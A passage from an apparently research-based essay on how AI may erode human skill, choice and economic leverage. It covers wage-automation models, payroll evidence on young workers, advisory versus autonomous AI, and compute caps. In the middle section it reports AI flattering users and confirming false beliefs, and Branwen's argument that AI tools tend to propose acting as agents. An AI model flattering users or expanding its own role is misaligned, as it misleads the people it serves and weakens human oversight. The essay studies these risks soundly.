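These trials suggest that the form of help may matter more than its accuracy. The fraction assistant had the right answer for everyone, yet people who asked for hints did better afterwards than people who asked for solutions. A cap on accuracy would make the help worse for both groups. A tutor that prompts people to try a problem before showing the answer would protect practice more directly, if people were willing to use it.

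Longer studies of working professionals are scarcer. Liu and her colleagues class a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, and much of the earlier evidence on loss of skill, as correlational. Such a study can show that doctors did worse after they started using AI, but not that AI was the cause. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' records show what people use AI for but not whether they could do the work alone, while experiments test this only with small groups and narrow tasks. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to tests of their unaided ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether AI is reducing skill across a whole population.

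### Deciding with AI advice

A person who keeps all their skill may still use AI advice badly. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite experimental work on radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) as evidence that experts often misinterpret AI recommendations. The problem extends beyond medicine. Aouad and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI often did no better than they would have otherwise, and that the losses were larger when they made decisions than when they created something. Most of that research used older systems, so it is better evidence of how people handle advice than of how good the advice is now.

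AI improves some people's decisions. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Otis and colleagues (2024) that gave small business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, but struggling owners did worse. Aouad and his co-authors report that stronger students in a university debating competition also gained more from AI because they were better at using its output.

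AI advice can therefore widen the gap between people who can judge it and people who can't, which gives us less reason to hope that AI will make expertise unnecessary. It also makes the errors that programmers missed in Shen and Tamkin's study more worrying, because people need to be able to find mistakes to supervise an AI system.

### Losing a skill and losing a choice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of real conversations, separates loss of skill from loss of choice. It counts someone as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A navigator with GPS who forgets how to steer by the stars loses a skill but can still choose where to go. By contrast, a busy person who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on plans to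 clear it, and get one that misstates their position. They could have written a better comment themselves, so they have lost no skill, but the AI's comment doesn't express their choice.

The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked mainly for conversations that *could* disempower someone, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user did afterwards or truly valued. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer.

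The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users kept asking for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and appeared to send them with little or no change. A few later regretted it and said the messages weren't really them. The AI misled people mostly by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution, and seldom by inventing facts.

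Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard these as minimum figures, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The classifications are also approximate. Claude's ratings came within one level of a human rater's over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

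Even at a rate of one in 1,300, a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users in the moment could unintentionally make the problem worse.

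Capping AI accuracy is meant to preserve people's reasons to learn. It wouldn't help someone whose AI flatters them, and less accurate advice could leave them with even more false beliefs. People who hand over moral or romantic decisions need a different remedy, such as an assistant that asks what they want before telling them what to do.

The two losses occur together when someone loses the skill they need to tell whether a choice is still theirs. A person who has relied on AI for years to judge colleagues, friends and political claims may be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. The trials lasted minutes and the conversation study looked at single chats, so neither could measure how often this happens.

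## Economic outcomes each position predicts, and the evidence so far

The four positions imply different outcomes for wages, growth and other economic measures. Their supporters have rarely forecast these outcomes, so parts of the table are inferences from their reasoning.

| | Broad automation erodes influence | People keep control as owners | Only discovery is a threat | Capability limits preserve influence |
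|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Rise, then collapse before machines can do everything | May fall to almost nothing, but income from capital can replace them | Hold up while human discoveries create new work | Hold up if the limit stops automation early enough |
| Labour share | Falls | Falls, perhaps close to zero | May fall without much harm | Levels off |
| Growth | Fast, even without machine discoveries | Fast | Moderate until machines do research, then possibly explosive | Slower than without the limit |
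| Ownership | Concentrated, and partly outside anyone's real control | Concentrated unless governments spread it | Matters less than who makes the discoveries | Depends on other policies |
| Political influence | Declines as firms and governments need people less | Lasts for owners, and for others only if they get capital | Lasts until machines out-invent people | Lasts where the limit keeps people necessary |
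| What would count against it | People in heavily automated places keep as much influence as people elsewhere | Owners with full legal title keep failing to get what they want | Influence falls where machines only apply known methods | Influence falls as fast under a limit as without one |

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, but their reason is that firms adopt AI slowly. They would expect wages and labour's share of income to change fairly little for decades.

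Rising wages in the early years would be consistent with every position in the table, so wage figures up to late 2026 are weak evidence about the dispute, unless there are signs in wages before they fall. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues rely on, wages fall without any such signs.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a huge number of small tasks that require different amounts of computing to automate. Adding up a spreadsheet requires very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground requires a lot, though people find it easy. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks also depend on one another, so a shortage of work on one reduces the value of the rest, just as a restaurant with ten cooks and one waiter gets little from its tenth cook.

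With one of the settings Korinek and Suh use for how strongly tasks depend on one another, their equations become:

output = A ÷ [s² ÷ K + (1 − s)² ÷ L]

wage = [output × (1 − s) ÷ L]² ÷ A

Here s is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. Suppose L and A are both 1 and K is 4, so the machines can do four times as much work as the people.

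| Tasks machines can do | Machine work per automated task | Human work per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 20.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 10.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

Each time machines take over a task, the workers who did it move to the tasks that still need people. The economy gets richer, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but more people compete to do them. The rise in value outweighs the added competition until machines can do about 55% of tasks. The wage peaks at 2.62 at that point and then falls.

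When 80% of tasks are automated, each human task gets as much work as each automated one, so labour is no longer scarce. An employer pays a worker only what it would pay for a machine that does the same amount of work. The wage is more than 60% below its peak, even though a fifth of tasks still need people. Automating that last fifth changes neither output nor wages.

More machines would have prevented the fall in wages, at least for a while. If K were 16 instead of 4 when automation reached 80%, output would be 12.5 and the wage 6.25. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a summary of the model for a wider audience, therefore describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do every task, the wage drops to 1 no matter how many machines there are.

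In the table, the labour share falls from 98% to 64% while wages are still rising, so it is an earlier warning sign than wages.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and labour receives 66% of income. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines reach that point within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but some stay human indefinitely. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

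The simulations aren't forecasts, because their 20-year and five-year dates come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. They are more useful for showing that the outcome depends on whether people keep doing some tasks and how fast the others are automated. People could also keep some tasks because others want a human judge or priest. Scarce land or minerals make the prospects for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources earn a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest simulation.

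The model gives a reason to doubt that new industries will always need staff. Korinek and Suh think that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If they are right, machines that can do the old tasks can do many of the new jobs too. But Korinek and Suh assume that the underlying tasks don't change, and nobody has a list of those tasks to check.

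The model also can't show whether workers would get anything after wages collapse, which is the question that divides Kulveit from Davidson. It has a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so when wages collapse, that household collects the profits instead and ends up richer. In a real economy, workers and shareholders are usually different people.

### What changes when machines do research

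As long as some tasks need people, a single round of automation raises the level of output but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Suppose machines in the example can do 60% of tasks and that share never rises. Doubling the machines from 4 to 8 raises output from 4 to 4.9, and doubling them again raises it to 5.5. Output can never exceed 6.25, because people still have to do the other 40% of tasks. For growth to continue, machines have to take over more tasks or somebody has to have new ideas.

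Korinek and Suh add new ideas with an equation that, in simplified notation, reads:

new ideas per year = A^θ × M^r × H^(1−r)

A is the stock of ideas, which also sets productivity. M is the number of machines used in research, H is the number of human researchers, and r is the share of research tasks that machines do. θ measures how much old ideas help people find new ones.

When people do all the research, r is 0. If θ is also 0, a fixed number of researchers adds the same number of ideas every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers. If their number rises by 1% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 1% a year too.

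Machines change this because ideas can pay for them. A new idea raises output, some of the extra output buys research machines, and those machines help produce more ideas. If the numbers of workers and researchers both grow at a rate n, the equations lead to a long-run rate of:

growth of ideas = n ÷ [(1 − θ) − r ÷ (1 − s)]

With θ at 0, s at 0.4 (machines do 40% of ordinary production) and n at 1%, raising r from 0 to 0.3 doubles the growth rate of ideas from 1% to 2% a year. As r approaches 0.6, the denominator approaches zero. Beyond 0.6 there is no steady rate, and growth keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers never rises. In the equations, output then becomes infinite within a finite time. That can't happen in reality, and Korinek and Suh expect a shortage of something like land or energy to prevent this.

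The threshold for runaway growth depends on how much of both production and research machines do. If machines did 80% of production instead of 40%, runaway growth would begin once they did 20% of research tasks. Many research tasks, such as cleaning data or running a standard test, involve no discovery. A country could therefore cross the threshold by automating these tasks and its factories, even if it forbade machines to make discoveries. This version of the model assumes that tasks can replace one another more easily than in the wage example, which makes runaway growth easier to reach.

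Ordinary automation can permanently speed up growth without any new ideas if machines take over every task. In the simulations, the economy then grows by 18% a year with productivity unchanged, because machines build more machines by known methods.

Machine discovery raises wages in this model. After the wage in the example has collapsed to 1, tripling productivity raises it to 3, above its old peak, while the labour share stays at 20%. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) reaches a similar result by simulating a different model, in which wages depend mainly on the stock of knowledge and the labour share mainly on capital per worker. Somebody worried about pay might therefore welcome the machines that are most dangerous according to the discovery argument. Workers would become richer while employers needed them no more than before, which is close to what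 Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Routine and genius work

An economy-wide equation doesn't show which workers lose when AI can produce new ideas. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides knowledge workers into two kinds. Routine workers extrapolate from what is already known, as when a junior doctor works through a standard list of diagnoses or a paralegal applies precedent. "Genius" workers produce a new answer for the question in front of them. The term is too strong, since the examples include a specialist who diagnoses an unusual case. The new answers are also "ephemeral", meaning that they don't add to the stock of knowledge.

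The model places questions along a line, with one known answer in the middle. At a distance d from that answer, the two kinds of worker produce:

value of a routine answer = 1 − d ÷ q, or 0 if d is greater than q

value of a genius answer = 1 − c × d²

A routine worker's guess becomes less reliable as distance increases, and is worthless beyond a distance of q. A genius gets the right answer at any distance but needs more effort as distance increases, at a rate set by c. Suppose q is 0.25, c is 2 for human geniuses, and AI geniuses are less efficient, with a c of 3.

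| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, and a manager should use them where they improve most on routine workers. In the example, this is at position 0.25, where routine workers become useless. Geniuses add less at the far end, where even they struggle. When AI geniuses arrive, the human geniuses move towards the edge, because their lead over AI grows from 0.01 near the known answer to 0.25 there. At first the manager still gives easy questions to routine workers, but eventually notices that an AI genius, now plentiful, is worth 0.97 on a question where a routine worker is worth 0.60. If AI is nearly as efficient as human geniuses, routine workers may lose all their work.

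In this model, machines that can create knowledge therefore displace the people who only apply it, and human inventors keep their jobs longest. A ban on machine discovery would protect routine workers, but only because the model includes no cheap machine for routine work. If it did, those workers could lose their jobs with or without the ban. Ide and Talamàs (2023) divide work differently, with less knowledgeable people doing routine work and passing the exceptions to experts. Garicano (2025), commenting on *Genius on Demand* in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data on displacement mixed.

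### Steps that machines can't do

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that machine discovery would make people unnecessary. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, he compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had superb engines but broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. AI might find promising drugs quickly, but somebody still has to run the trials, set up manufacturing and satisfy regulators.

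If a drug takes four years to find and six to test, AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. New medicines would reach patients only 1.7 times as quickly, and the people who run trials would matter more than before. Frey also stresses knowledge that nobody has written down. Foreign delegations visited Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained what his workers knew about sequencing, tooling and fixing problems.

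This is a good objection to the runaway growth in the last equation, where machine work substitutes fairly easily for missing human work. It also supports the view that people keep some influence by being needed. Frey calls humans "the world's most decisive bottlenecks", and someone who can delay everything has bargaining power. But only the people at the bottleneck have that power, so hospital staff who run drug trials might gain a great deal while a former bookkeeper would gain nothing.

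Bottlenecks can also hide how close wages are to collapsing. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which tasks depend very strongly on one another and machines can do ten times as much work as people. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, but from about 83% onwards they fall by roughly 85%. Shortly before human work lost most of its value, rising wages would give people their best evidence yet that it was irreplaceable.

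### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, comes closest so far to testing these models. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. The study keeps the same set of firms throughout, so firms joining or leaving ADP can't distort the trend. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mostly using GPT-4's ratings of which tasks a language model could help with.

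Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no widespread loss of jobs to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% below what it would have been had it kept pace with the others, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

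The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Pay hardly changed. Starting salaries for young recruits were not clearly related to exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes figures on how often Claude's users hand a task over entirely and how often they work on it with the AI. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where handing tasks over is more common, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in that rate. There is no such link for working together, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster where that is common. As Frey would expect, young people have also done worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks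 and written procedures, while experienced workers have done better where the knowledge comes from practice.

A later update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, from 21 October 2026, reports that the decline among young workers in exposed jobs has deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. The decline is largest among young software developers and customer service workers, while the number of young home health aides has risen.

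### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they haven't shown what caused the pattern they describe. Critics have proposed several causes other than AI. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups stays at about 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it might miss the effect on office jobs. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain with interest rates alone.

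Controlling for education weakens the result much more. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which could easily be chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates more because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

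The trend also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, surged during the pandemic and started falling in mid-2020. By late 2022 it was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level. It then fell about another 17 points, though it should have stopped falling if firms had only been correcting a boom. But with the researchers' broadest set of controls, the effect becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so the dashboard's notes attribute the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI.

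Remote work is another possible explanation for the gap. In the payroll data, accounting for it narrows the gap only to about 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more.

The most serious doubt is whether the pattern extends beyond ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. However, SIEPR, an economic policy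 institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK.

AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, since it explains the timing, the age pattern and the link with tasks handed over to AI better than any alternative does. Nobody knows how much, and 19% is best treated as an upper estimate. In the year to the dashboard's latest update, employment also fell by 3.6% among young women in the *least* exposed occupations, so AI isn't the only problem for young workers.

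### What the figures mean for the four positions

Drago and Laine predicted that firms would start by hiring fewer graduates, and the payroll data fit that first step. The data fit anticipatory disinvestment equally well, in which firms cut recruitment because of what they expect software to do later. The data don't show the later steps Drago and Laine predicted, in which firms dismiss experienced staff and managers. Employment in the most exposed jobs has kept growing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a technology that spreads slowly.

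The evidence so far gives little support to the discovery argument. The jobs where young people have lost ground rely on documented knowledge, which software can apply without inventing anything. Defenders could correctly reply that having a job is not the same as having agency. But missing a first job can still reduce agency later, because a graduate whom a firm never hired misses the training and can't threaten to quit.

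Adoption figures are even less informative about control. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that close to half of American workers use AI. The US Census Bureau also asks firms whether they use it, but a firm could answer yes if one employee edits emails with a chatbot or if AI agents choose all its suppliers. The answers would be more useful if firms reported which decisions they no longer make themselves.

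The labour share is a better indicator, because it falls early in Korinek and Suh's model and measures how much of a country's income comes from work. In the United States, a drop from the usual 60% or so to 50% within a few years would be a strong sign of broad automation, if it appeared mainly in industries that use a lot of AI. A drop of one or two points would mean little, since a few very large companies can cause it by having a profitable year. A stable share doesn't prove that people are keeping their influence, because ten researchers on enormous salaries could receive the same share of a company's income as the 1,000 people who used to work there.

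### How to measure influence

Employment, pay and the labour share are all indirect evidence about influence, and hardly any study of AI measures political leverage itself. Two countries could have the same wages even if strikes had force in only one of them. Several measures would tell them apart:

- *Output during a strike.* If a port normally moves 10,000 containers a week, researchers could compare how many it moves when the dockers walk out, before and after it automates its cranes. A rise from 500 to 8,000 would show that the dockers had lost most of their leverage, even if none had yet lost a job. The terms on which later strikes end would show whether employers had noticed.
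- *Who wins when interests differ.* Opinion polls show where wage earners and owners of capital want different laws. Counting how often the law follows each group, in more and less automated countries, would test whether the vote depends on voters being needed.
- *The number of people who can refuse.* For a given policy, such as deporting a minority or cutting off a benefit, a researcher could count how many officials would have to refuse before the government could no longer carry it out, and how quickly it could replace them.
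- *Work without AI.* An organisation could switch its systems off for a day and record how much of its normal work the staff can still do. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether they were losing the ability to take the work back.
- *Corrections that people actually make.* Auditors could plant errors in AI recommendations and record how often the person in charge finds them and has the authority to overrule the system.
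- *Control by owners.* Tax and share registers could show what part of AI companies belongs to people outside the richest tenth. Shareholder votes would show whether owning it lets them change anything, which is the point that Davidson and Kulveit dispute.

The wider comparisons would have the same problem as the studies of oil. Employers may automate first in ports where dockers are strong, in order to weaken them, so these ports might still have more militant workers years after automating. Researchers would need cases in which something unrelated to politics determined which employers automated first, such as a storm that destroyed one port's old cranes but not its neighbour's.

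## What limits would cost and whether they could be kept

A port that automates its cranes weakens its dockers, but it may also move more goods. Keeping people necessary by law means giving up some of what machines could produce, and anyone who breaks the law can capture part of that output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) offers a way to work out how large that output is and who would get it, by comparing AI that works by itself with AI that only advises people.

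### Autonomous AI and AI that only advises

In their model, people's knowledge ranges from 0 to 1. Every job involves a problem of random difficulty, and someone with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of these problems alone. A person who gets stuck can ask someone who knows more, but answering takes up the helper's time. Firms therefore divide people into workers, who do the routine jobs, and solvers, who help with problems the workers can't solve. AI adds a large supply of identical agents. Autonomous agents can both do jobs and give advice, but if AI may only advise, a person has to do every job.

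Suppose that knowledge varies evenly across the population, that answering a question takes half as long as a job, and that the AI's knowledge is 0.85. Ide and Talamàs use these values in one of their illustrations. Suppose also that there are three AI agents for every person, which is an invented figure. If each solved problem is worth 1, their equations give these results:

| | No AI | Autonomous AI | AI that only advises |
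|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with knowledge of 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay with knowledge of 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Pay with knowledge of 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pay with knowledge of 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Computer owners' income per person | 0 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Output per person | 0.69 | 3.26 | 0.87 |

When AI can only advise, there is more computing power than people can use, so renting it costs nothing. Someone who knows nothing can ask the AI about every job, solve 85% of the problems and keep the full 0.85 this earns.

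An autonomous agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so the people it advises must together pay it that much. One agent has time to help two people who know nothing. Between them they produce 1.70, pay the agent 0.85 and keep about 0.43 each.

The most knowledgeable person gains from AI autonomy because she can supervise machines. AI agents get stuck on 15% of their jobs, and each question takes her half as long as a job, so she can support about 13.3 agents. With her help they produce 13.3 units of output, and renting them costs 11.3, which leaves her 2.00. If AI can only advise, she has to work with people instead, and they cost more because free AI advice has raised what they can earn elsewhere.

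Output is much higher with autonomy because the agents no longer need a person for each job. But all the extra output goes to the owners of the computers, and average pay is lower than under the advice-only rule. Ide and Talamàs prove that, in general, output is higher with autonomy and the effects on the least and most knowledgeable people are opposite. A weaker autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable worse off than no AI would, because the best solvers switch to supervising machines and the least knowledgeable get help from less able people. They cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors.

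The model treats people's knowledge as fixed, so it leaves out the loss of skill that Acemoglu and colleagues fear from asking AI about everything. It also leaves out research. The basic version has no unemployment, because there are always more jobs than people and machines can do. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that jobs run out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

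The model also leaves out political influence, which matters a great deal. If everyone in the example went on strike, output would fall to zero under the advice-only rule, but autonomous AI agents would still produce 2.55, or 78% of normal output. The rule would therefore preserve the bargaining power that comes from being needed. But the person who knows nothing is needed only because of the rule, since all she does is put questions to a machine and carry out the answers. If the rule ended, she would lose that power and half her pay.

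### Who gains by breaking the limit

About seven in eight workers in the example earn more under the advice-only rule than with autonomous AI, so a democracy might well vote for it. Computer owners would have a strong reason to break it, because a machine left idle under the rule could earn its owner 0.85 if secretly allowed to work alone. Each additional machine would add 0.85 to output if it could work autonomously but nothing under the rule, so the temptation grows as companies build more data centres.

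In the example, a country that dropped the rule would nearly quadruple its output. A 10% tax on computer owners' income would then raise more than enough to compensate every worker who lost out, so the limit is a very expensive way to support pay. The better argument for it is that compensated workers would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. The difference in output would probably not be the same in a real country, since it depends on the example's invented number of agents. Ide and Talamàs leave measuring it to future research.

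Countries would also disagree about the limit. The same AI can be less capable than the typical solver in a rich country and more capable than the typical solver in a poor one. In the rich country, it would mainly compete with people who do routine work, while in the poor country it could solve problems that few people there can. The poor country's least knowledgeable workers might gain from autonomous AI while those in the rich country lost. The poor country's government would then have little reason to sign a treaty banning autonomous AI.

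### Why tools tend to become agents

A firm might choose to use AI only for advice, even where no law forbids autonomy. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such restraint is unstable. The essay responds to a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps. Tools and agents both calculate the best action, but a tool shows it to the user while an agent takes it. Karnofsky thought developers could simply leave out the step of taking the action.

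Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process makes the total time depend more on the remaining steps. Suppose a firm spends 20 minutes on each order, ten on software processing and ten on a person's check. Making the software 100 times faster cuts the total only to 10.1 minutes, but dropping the check as well cuts it to 0.1 minutes. As the software gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time, so the firm saves a larger share by dropping it.

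The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by answering the question and taking no further action. It can also choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next, so it can learn more from less data. Bengio's Scientist AI would keep part of this advantage, because it would choose experiments and leave people to run them. Relying on people would add little time to a drug trial that lasts a year, but it would greatly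 slow software research, where a test may take less than a second.

The essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI tool asked for the best plan may propose one in which it acts as an agent, since it is one of its owner's most useful resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues more simply that AI companies build agents because customers want them.

Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Some decisions also gain nothing from speed. A patient considering surgery isn't better off if software consents for her in a tenth of a second. Firms will also keep a human check that saves more than it costs. Suppose a check costs $5 per order and prevents a $10,000 error once in every 1,000 orders. It saves an average of $10 per order, so it is worth keeping. If better software makes that error only once in 10,000 orders, the check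 saves an average of $1 and is no longer worth keeping. Liability rules such as Aguirre's therefore protect the checker's job only while the software makes enough costly mistakes that people can catch.

### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think no limit on automation can last. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the valley below. As evidence, they point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Societies that had no contact with one another also developed writing, metalworking and bureaucracy.

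Barnett and his co-authors discount nuclear power as an example because governments could restrict it and largely rely on coal and gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else has the same effect, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also list other failed attempts at control, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been possible for only about a generation.

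The founders also believe full automation would be good, partly because it could bring cures that greatly extend people's lives. Delaying such cures would be a serious drawback of any limit that slows medical research. But the founders have a stake in the argument, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who also co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replies directly to Mechanize's founders. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. He cites renewable energy as an example of people steering technology, because governments subsidised it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He also calls the Mechanize argument unfalsifiable, because if a society does without a technology, the founders can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage or that the society will adopt it later.

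Drago's strongest examples, subsidies for solar panels and the race to the moon, show that governments can speed up a technology they want. They don't show that governments can hold back a technology somebody else wants, which a limit would have to do. The examples do support his own proposal to build AI that makes people more productive and competes with AI that replaces them. He thinks developers should build it soon, while ordinary people still have the money to buy it.

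Matthijs Maas gives better evidence of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and treaties ended American attempts to control the weather in war. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that states built are much easier to remember than those they never built.

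So the record is mixed even for nuclear weapons, the test that Barnett and his co-authors chose. But many of the abandoned projects were costly, unreliable or easy to replace, and Maas doubts that AI resembles the projects that states gave up most easily. Those often needed years of spending before they produced anything useful, and a single institution controlled the work. AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another and can sell each new version.

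The Mechanize founders concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate how people use it. Most losses of agency in offices, courts and ministries come from how organisations use AI, so regulating use may be enough to prevent many of them. A 30-year delay would cover most of a person's working life, even if full automation eventually came.

### What inspectors could measure

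Computing power is the easiest thing to control, because the most advanced chips are physical goods that pass through customs. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

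The rule shows that a government can trace chips beyond the first buyer, but it doesn't limit what AI can do. President Trump suggested the same week that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a policy protects a country's lead. A capability limit would have to apply to the leading country too, and stay in force after better chips appeared.

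A fixed cap on computing also weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that now needs ten times the cap would become legal in just over two years, and one that needs 100 times the cap in just over four. In this example, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would delay these systems but not prevent them.

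Regulators could lower the cap each year to keep up. After five years, the cap would need to be 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers used to train the leading models of early 2025. The lowered cap would also be much harder to enforce. At the speeds Aguirre gives for Nvidia's H100 chips, a developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach the original cap within a year, but only about 130 to reach the lowered one. Inspectors can find a data centre with 32,000 chips from its electricity use alone, but 130 chips fit in a few rooms.

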